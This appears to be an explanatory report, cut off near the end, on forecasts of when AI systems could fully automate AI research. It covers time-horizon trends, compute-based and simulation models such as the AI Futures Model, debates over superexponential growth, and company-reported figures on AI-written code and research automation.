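# When AI could automate AI research: the case for a few years, the case for decades, and why 2027 is in dispute

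## What is the threshold, and what are the two scenarios?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive now depend mostly on when AI systems will be able to do essentially all the work of AI research and development (R&D) without human researchers. That point is the research-automation threshold, or the threshold for short. Informed people put it anywhere from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. They also disagree about how quickly things would change afterwards.

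I. J. Good, a British mathematician, published the underlying idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the core of the argument. A machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build machines better than any people could design, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Boys Who Cried AI, a site that collects failed forecasts, lists his prediction that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

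Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each generation of machines took as long to design its successor as people had taken, progress would be steady, with fewer people involved. The loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, is now called recursive self-improvement. One possible outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of ordinary progress happen within months. Good also assumed a machine better than people at everything, whereas present-day forecasters need only a machine good enough at one job.

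### Why AI research and not the whole economy

AI research may well be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over completely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own workflows and a strong commercial motive to automate them. Few of these advantages apply to nursing or construction. This is still a forecast, partly by interested parties, since the paper's authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

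Automating AI research would also feed back into AI development. An AI that finds a more efficient training method improves the next model directly, and the company can put that model to work on research almost at once, whereas an AI that reads X-rays well makes hospitals more productive but does little for the next model. Better hardware helps too, but Chan and colleagues note that it typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years, so they concentrate on software. Earlier technologies have also fed back into themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design tools, but AI systems could take over more of the feedback loop as they replace people on a growing share of the tasks.

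Forecasts for the whole economy also have a vague target. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two milestones sound nearly alike, yet the dates are 69 years apart. It is easier to check whether an AI company still needs its researchers, at least from inside the company.

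### The stages of AI research and the milestones on them

Improving an AI model takes several kinds of work. A researcher has an idea, say a new way of filtering the training data, and an engineer writes the code for it. The team tries it on small models, reads the results and decides whether to keep it. The changes it keeps go into a large training run, which produces the next model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reduces AI research to two skills and a resource. The skills are coding, which turns ideas into running experiments, and *research taste*, the judgement used to set directions, select experiments and learn from them. The resource is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, which excludes the final training run.

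An Automated Coder would take over only the coding, and people would still supply the ideas and choose between them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The exact test is whether a present-day company with no human coders, using up to 5% of its computing power to run the AI, would move as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI.

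Older forecasts from the same group used a stricter milestone, the *superhuman coder*. That system had to match a company with thirty times as many coders, all as good as its best one and thirty times as fast. Forecast dates for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable.

A Superhuman AI Researcher also has research taste. A company with such a system would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. To qualify, the AI must pass the test for an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a human staff whose members are all as skilled as the top researcher. The AI Futures Project considers human researchers obsolete at that point, so this milestone is nearly the same as the threshold.

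A later milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecast is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at nearly every task. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at the same time. Artificial superintelligence is more capable still, with a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional. The group admits that its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough. This is a weakness for anyone who wants a date for transformative AI, because a system might run an AI laboratory superbly and still be mediocre at law or diplomacy.

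Large training runs are hard to place on this scale because no milestone removes the need for them. They can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for the results unless it found a way to train with less or improved an existing model instead. Some of the acceleration also comes before the threshold. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

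### Two unknowns: the date and the speed

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will be reached, and in this report that milestone is usually the threshold. Takeoff is the period of change after the threshold. Someone can be confident about one and have no idea about the other.

The usual names for takeoff speeds are misleading, because a "slow" takeoff could still be fast by historical standards. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano compares a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. CeSIA uses "fast" only for dramatic gains over days or hours. Chan and colleagues define an explosion more loosely, as years of progress within months or less, and forecasts of research automation mostly concern roughly that pace. Speed is also distinct from continuity, since a takeoff at any speed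 can be smooth or contain jumps.

OpenAI's leadership laid out the combinations in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI that can do almost everything. It could come soon or far in the future, and the takeoff could be slow or fast. With example dates for the threshold, the four cases look like this:

| | Fast takeoff: years of ordinary progress within months | Slow takeoff: progress spread over years or decades |
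|---|---|---|
| **Early threshold** (2027 to 2030) | Rapid change begins in a world much like today's. | AI does the research soon, but progress stays nearer its familiar pace. Most of the time to adapt comes after the threshold. |
| **Late threshold** (2040s) | Two decades without an explosion, then rapid change. | AI spreads through the economy for decades, and automating research brings no sharp break. |

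Both scenarios are in the fast column. In the early scenario, AI systems take over AI research between 2027 and 2030, and rapid change follows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on where to direct effort when the date is uncertain, describes a version with full automation by the end of 2027. In that version, one of today's leading American companies very probably automates AI research first, and software drives most of the intelligence explosion. Governments and most industries have adopted little AI, and there is no binding international agreement on transformative AI.

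Some well-known forecasts point to that window. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put his median date for an Automated Coder, which falls short of the threshold, at mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* moved many people towards earlier dates, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

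The late scenario also ends in rapid change, but AI reaches the threshold only in the 2040s, perhaps because present methods reach their limits or the growth in computing power slows. The change then starts from quite different conditions. In Forethought's sketch for 2045, AI has probably been part of ordinary economic life for years, and China is about as likely as the United States to lead.

Researchers disagree about whether a late threshold would bring rapid change. Forethought expects a slower takeoff the later the threshold comes, because if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, that delays the threshold and also slows progress after it. The AI Futures Project's model likewise tends to pair early dates with fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo is not sure that his own model is right about this. He partly suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, because vast computing power would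 have accumulated by then and the first methods to cross the threshold would use it wastefully, leaving a lot of room for quick gains.

OpenAI's statement similarly argues for expecting a slower takeoff if the threshold comes early, because there would be less spare computing power to use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also holds that a slow takeoff is more likely with an early date. So date and speed may well be correlated, but there is no agreement on whether an earlier threshold goes with a slower or a faster takeoff.

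A slow takeoff remains possible whether it starts early or late. Chan and colleagues take an explosion seriously but list four frictions that work against one. Each further advance may need more research effort than the last. Experiments need computing power and data, whose growth may be limited. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, especially training runs, take time. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. Much depends on whether AI research labour grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Many at OpenAI thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four cases.

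### The measures that recur

A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. The model may take only minutes on a task that takes a person hours. The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen rate. In December 2025, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

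The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Anthropic keeps its own internal version, the AECI. Such an index has the same biases as its benchmarks. METR warned that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

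**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as much computing power as before, and its methods get three times as much out of each unit, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. Forecasters can use this measure to combine hardware spending and research progress. Automated researchers could raise effective compute first by improving algorithms, since building another data centre would take much longer.

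**Labour uplift** is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The same work now takes 55% of a week, an uplift of about 1.8, so measuring uplift by the amount of code produced would exaggerate it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), giving his own view in a METR note, applied standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some colleagues disagree with him.

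Asking people how much AI helps them also has problems. Gains in speed have to be separated from gains in value, which METR (2026) tried to do in a survey on the use of AI tools, defining value as what workers, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. People also aren't good judges of their own gains. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic researchers estimated an uplift of about 4 from the company's Mythos model, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true increase at about 1.6.

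The **pace of progress** is how fast overall AI capability rises compared with an earlier period. It grows by less than labour uplift because labour is only one of the inputs, and a researcher who works three times as fast still has to wait for the same chips. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives figures for both from METR's November report. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Scores on the AECI had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

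AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI labour, so the pace alone doesn't show how much of the research is automated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing growth curves to four capability metrics and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

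## How do forecasters turn present trends into a date?

Nobody can directly measure how close AI research is to full automation, so forecasters pick something they can measure, guess what level of it would mean full automation, and project when AI will reach that level. Early forecasts used computing power. Most newer ones use METR's time horizons, either by extending the trend or by including it in a simulation of how an AI company makes progress. People argue mostly about the trend, but changing the guessed level can shift the date just as much.

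### Compute anchors

The oldest method uses the human brain's computing power as a benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000, and both predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s.

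In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model as capable as a brain, rather than how much it takes to run a brain, as earlier forecasters had done. She then projected how much effective compute developers could afford for a single training run in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Her median for transformative AI was 2050.

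As an invented example, suppose the required training run is 10,000 times larger than today's largest and effective compute grows eightfold a year, which puts the date about four and a half years away. If the requirement is a thousand times higher still, that adds only a little over three years at the same pace, but ten years if growth has slowed by then to one doubling a year. So a huge error about the brain may matter less than how long computing power keeps growing quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this fast growth will end soon after 2030 because further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. On that view, AI either reaches the threshold before the growth slows or reaches it many years later through slower gains in efficiency.

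Later versions, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, account for automation speeding up AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster. They split the research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Davidson's original settings gave 2040, and GATE gives 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the actual growth in compute and algorithms, which was faster than he expected.

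In *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Convergence Analysis traces compute-based forecasts of an early date to two claims, that computing power will remain the main driver of progress and that developers will have enough of it by 2035. Either claim could be wrong, because progress might be limited by a lack of data or require new algorithms, and developers might not have enough money or electricity for larger training runs. It is also hard to set a useful upper limit on the size of the required training run.

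The AI Futures Project considers the method's track record surprisingly good, since the old forecasts hold up better than most people's views at the time would have. That assessment is generous to Moravec, whose first date passed sixteen years ago. The dates Kurzweil and Legg gave have not yet arrived.

### METR's time horizons

Cotra had to infer the requirement from biology. By 2025 forecasters had a record of what AI models could do, and many summarised it with METR's time horizons. METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original set of tasks with a larger one, and many of the estimates changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose by about half an hour.

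| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

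The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March 2026, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The last figure comes from METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, or once every four and a half months.

The estimated rate depends on the starting year. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, close to the original seven months. The doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

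A forecaster who uses the fastest rate must assume that the cause of the recent speed-up will continue. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. AI companies began to scale it up rapidly in 2024, when it used only a small part of their training compute. Once it uses most of the compute, they can't keep expanding it at the same pace. For that reason, Kokotajlo expected in December 2025 that growth would fall back towards its long-run average, and *METR Time Horizons* likewise gives a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess. Even a temporary speed-up would bring the date forward, because two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, a gain that takes about two years at the old pace.

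METR's series can't show whether the slowdown has begun, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has few failures to fit a curve to, and the task length at which success drops to 50% lies beyond most of the data. A handful of tasks can then shift the estimate by hours. Epoch AI's index has no such ceiling, and in mid-2026 it was still rising at around 15 points a year, the faster pace that began in 2024.

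Longer tasks would let METR measure longer time horizons, but METR has to find skilled people to do each task, and the cost rises with the task's length. Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have given up measuring horizons by 2027. In an informal poll, METR's own staff gave only about a 60% chance that they would have a comparable figure to report at the end of 2026.

METR's horizons could be too low or too high for AI research as a whole. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing some software jobs that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy to check. Those systems had moderately sophisticated scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. METR has mostly used simpler scaffolding, so its horizons may understate what a company could get out of the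 same model. But METR's tasks are also tidier than much of real research, in which somebody has to work out what the task is, so its horizons may overstate how well a model would do at that research.

### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon AI would need, counts the doublings from the present horizon to that one, and multiplies by the doubling time.

If the starting point is 16 hours in March 2026 and the requirement is one working year, about 2,000 hours, the requirement is 125 times the starting point, or about seven doublings. These would take 28 months at four months each, ending in July 2028, or 49 months at seven months each, ending in April 2030. The table repeats the calculation for one working month and for three working years.

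| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | April 2028 | January 2029 | March 2031 |

The choice of requirement matters about as much as the choice of trend. At a four-month doubling time, raising the requirement from one month to three years delays the date by about 20 months. For a one-year requirement, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by 21 months. The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. If its true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time.

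The success rate a forecaster requires affects the date more than the starting point does. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-and-a-half-hour tasks with 50% success, but only tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes with 80% success. The gap is nearly four doublings, so a forecaster who thinks research needs 80% reliability has to add about 15 months if task length doubles every four months, or more than two years if it doubles every seven.

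METR's data doesn't show which requirement is right. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic both worked on the AI Futures Project's first timeline model in 2025, but Lifland put the horizon of a superhuman coder at ten years and Jurkovic put it at six weeks. Lifland has since moved to about 125 years for an Automated Coder, while a reader who debated the point with the AI Futures Project thought that one month at 80% might be enough. One month and 125 years are more than ten doublings apart, so forecasters who agree on the trend could still give dates three and a half years apart if the horizon doubles every four months, or over six years apart if it doubles every seven.

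### The AI Futures Model

A straight line on a chart also leaves out things that could bend it. Companies can't go on adding chips and staff at present rates indefinitely, which would slow the trend, and growing help from AI would quicken it. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates an AI company with both effects included. The horizon trend serves mainly to fix how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the simulation works out when the company gets there. It runs as a loop:

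1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
2. Human coders move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. One coding task is a poor substitute for another, so the unautomated tasks hold up the rest. Extra labour also has diminishing returns, and with the default settings a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much.
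3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through. Even with unlimited coders, it would run short of chips.
4. Research taste multiplies the value of the experiments. By default, a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as a median one.
5. Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort, which makes the software more efficient. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

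The fifth step has an equation behind it. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the percentage rate of improvement the same. With β at 0.5, that means about 41% more effort per doubling.

The model uses the same equations throughout, but the source of the acceleration changes. Until the Automated Coder arrives, nearly all of it comes from faster coding. After that, experiment compute is the bottleneck, so more coding help does little, and acceleration depends on how quickly AI acquires research taste. The model assumes that AI's taste improves with effective compute and that AI replaces each researcher whose taste it exceeds. This second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it goes quickly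 if AI already has good taste when it takes over the coding.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and its research taste improves while ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without new chips. That happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings. In his median case, if progress came only from better taste, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. A fast takeoff would also need growth in computing power.

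The model has 33 parameters. The forecasters give each one a range, draw values at random, run the simulation many times and look at the spread of dates. They acknowledge that only some of the values have data behind them and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the output by hand. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of data, and his 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. With a range that wide, the model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for picking a year.

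### Does each doubling get easier?

The forecast date depends far more on how much progress each doubling of the time horizon takes than on any other assumption. If every doubling takes as much progress as the last, the trend is an ordinary exponential. If every doubling takes a little less, growth is superexponential and the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The AI Futures Model represents this assumption with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

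The earlier example shows why. It started from 16 hours in March 2026, with a doubling time of four months. If the first doubling still takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one working year after 21 months instead of 28, and 125 working years after 31 months instead of 56. It becomes infinite after 40 months. Raising the required horizon from one working year to 125 therefore delays the date by only 10 months, compared with 28 before. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, the horizon takes more than nine years to reach 125 working years.

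Kokotajlo favours the superexponential on theoretical grounds. Some future AI will presumably beat people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would have no upper limit. In his toy model, a person starts a task slowly but keeps making progress, while an AI starts further ahead and then progresses more slowly than the person. The time horizon is the point at which the person catches up. As the AI's rate of progress approaches the person's, that horizon grows without limit.

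A physicist among the AI Futures Project's readers objected to the idea that an AI's time horizon could become infinite. He argued that any real system is finite, and that an AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, because ten years is about as much uninterrupted programming as a person does in a career. Chess engines passed the best human players long ago and have kept improving at an ordinary pace. Another reader replied that people can do things a field mouse could never do, however long it had, so the human horizon measured in mouse-hours is infinite. Kokotajlo accepted that an exponential trend with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative. With his own settings, switching to a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but using the recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

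The pseudonymous physicist titotal had already attacked this assumption in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The target was the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same forecasting group in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. About 40% of the forecasters' probability went to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time for infinitely many doublings was

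4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

That sum doesn't include the present time horizon. As titotal observed, AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still reach a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran a similar test in the forecasters' own code, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full simulation, which also included slower curves, still gave a median of 2035.

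Past data could not show that this was the right curve. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters had argued that going from week-long to year-long projects takes few new skills compared with going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

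Another criticism was that, when run backwards, the model implied that AI had made research on AI 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%. A further criticism was that, for their preferred version of the model, the forecasters presented a curve fitted to a benchmark of AI research tasks but entered the date by hand.

The forecasters accepted several of the errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they stood by their approach. They defended superexponential growth mainly at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten. They also thought estimating an important factor without data was better than leaving it out. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the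 median for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, partly supports the forecasters and finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

Corrections alone delayed the date by more than two years, which is a serious concession. But titotal's two curves show only that the data don't settle which is right, and that isn't evidence for a plain exponential either. The December 2025 model moved the date by more than any new measurement had. On the closest comparison, it put the superhuman coder five years later than the original *AI 2027* model did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from partial automation, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the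 need for experiment compute.

### A simpler model from METR

Kwa's answer to all this was to leave time horizons out. His model has eight parameters and a single kind of research work, with no separate research taste. It has two equations. In the first, research effort comes from labour and compute:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as many people if AI does half of the tasks, and a hundred times as many if AI does 99%. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute speed up research. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundred times as much labour makes research only about two and a half times as fast.

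The second equation turns progress into automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. With Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

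A rough calculation comes close to Kwa's result. He assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. With v in the middle of its range, going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 490,000 times as much effective compute, which takes 5.1 years at that rate. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, so the calculation gives 2031 or a little later. In the full model, automation also speeds up software progress, and growth in computing power slows after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, which the METR note gives as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

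Kwa made the model cautious on purpose. It has no superexponential growth, AI never does quite all of the work, and doing more of one task can't make up for another left undone. The assumption that extra compute can always make up for a shortage of labour is less cautious. The result is most sensitive to v and to β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the date only to 2034. The date moves past 2036 only if both β and the difficulty of turning better AI into automation are high.

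Kwa concludes from this that under any reasonable model, superhuman AI researchers arrive before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new way to turn resources into better models, which is roughly what people who expect a late date predict. His date also doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Model, because he took his parameter ranges largely from other timeline models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise and doubts that anyone can test it on the years before 2026, when AI was automating very little research.

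His model does replace the hard question of what time horizon AI needs to take over research with one people can at least try to measure, which is how much work AI saves them now. Kokotajlo had also wanted to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to coders, but the data didn't exist. Later in 2026, he and his colleagues made this their preferred method. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at present, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

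Errors in the two endpoints change the date less here than they do with time horizons. The date slips by five months if the present uplift is only 1.5, and by about the same amount if an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 40. The doubling time is the weak input. Much of the evidence for it comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would mean a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because other researchers he trusts thought progress was slower.

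## How much AI research can AI already do?

AI writes most of the code at some of the leading AI companies. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task on their own, can also run long series of experiments if a program can score the results. They are much worse at choosing research questions and judging whether an answer is good. Most figures on automation come from the AI companies, and outsiders can check few of them. Independent tests are smaller and their results are less favorable, but they go out of date within months as new models appear.

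### Code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code. Its figure earlier in 2026 was 50%, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

A company can report a high share of AI-written code without having automated much of its engineers' work. An engineer might describe a change in detail, reject two attempts and correct the third, and the result would still count as AI-written. AI also makes code easier to produce, so people produce more of it, and the AI share rises even if they write as much by hand as before. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. If its contributors still wrote 15% of their code by hand, the eightfold rise in merged code would mean 1.2 times as much handwritten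 code as before.

A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. It found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Engineers at an AI company could send such changes back for another try, but that takes up their time, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

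### What the companies report about research tasks

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index assigns levels to the company's AI research according to how large a part Claude plays. Work at level AL4, which Claude leads and people supervise, rose from under 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, AI at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the tasks. So for most of the work, Claude was a collaborator and a person still led. The same post puts the number of agents running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform at about 30,000.

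Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's part in the work, the index is too high, and nobody outside the company can re-rate a sample to check. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a grading error, but the 26% figure is much less certain than the increase.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system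 would come much closer to the threshold than the intern does.

OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using 10% each used more than $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour blocks of agent running time) for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on something a person would never have attempted.

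The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But available computing power grew over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

OpenAI's data on whether the agents succeed are more useful. The company sorted real requests from its researchers by how long a person would need to complete them, and had an AI classifier judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once.

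The technology writer Ramez Naam used the same chart to argue the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He read it as showing an 80% time horizon of only about 15 minutes, with no upward trend. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, on its tidier tasks, was about four times as long. Naam's reading and OpenAI's can both be right. For example, if success on four-hour tasks rose from 40% to 60%, agents would be more useful even if the 80% horizon stayed the same. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, 15 minutes is very short for agents meant to work unsupervised.

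Other companies publish less. The Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, with people stepping in for critical decisions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The work MiniMax describes (literature searches, tracking experiments, debugging, fixing code) resembles what OpenAI says its intern does.

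### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), the document that describes its tests and safeguards for the new models. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, did not reach it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in that family's system card.

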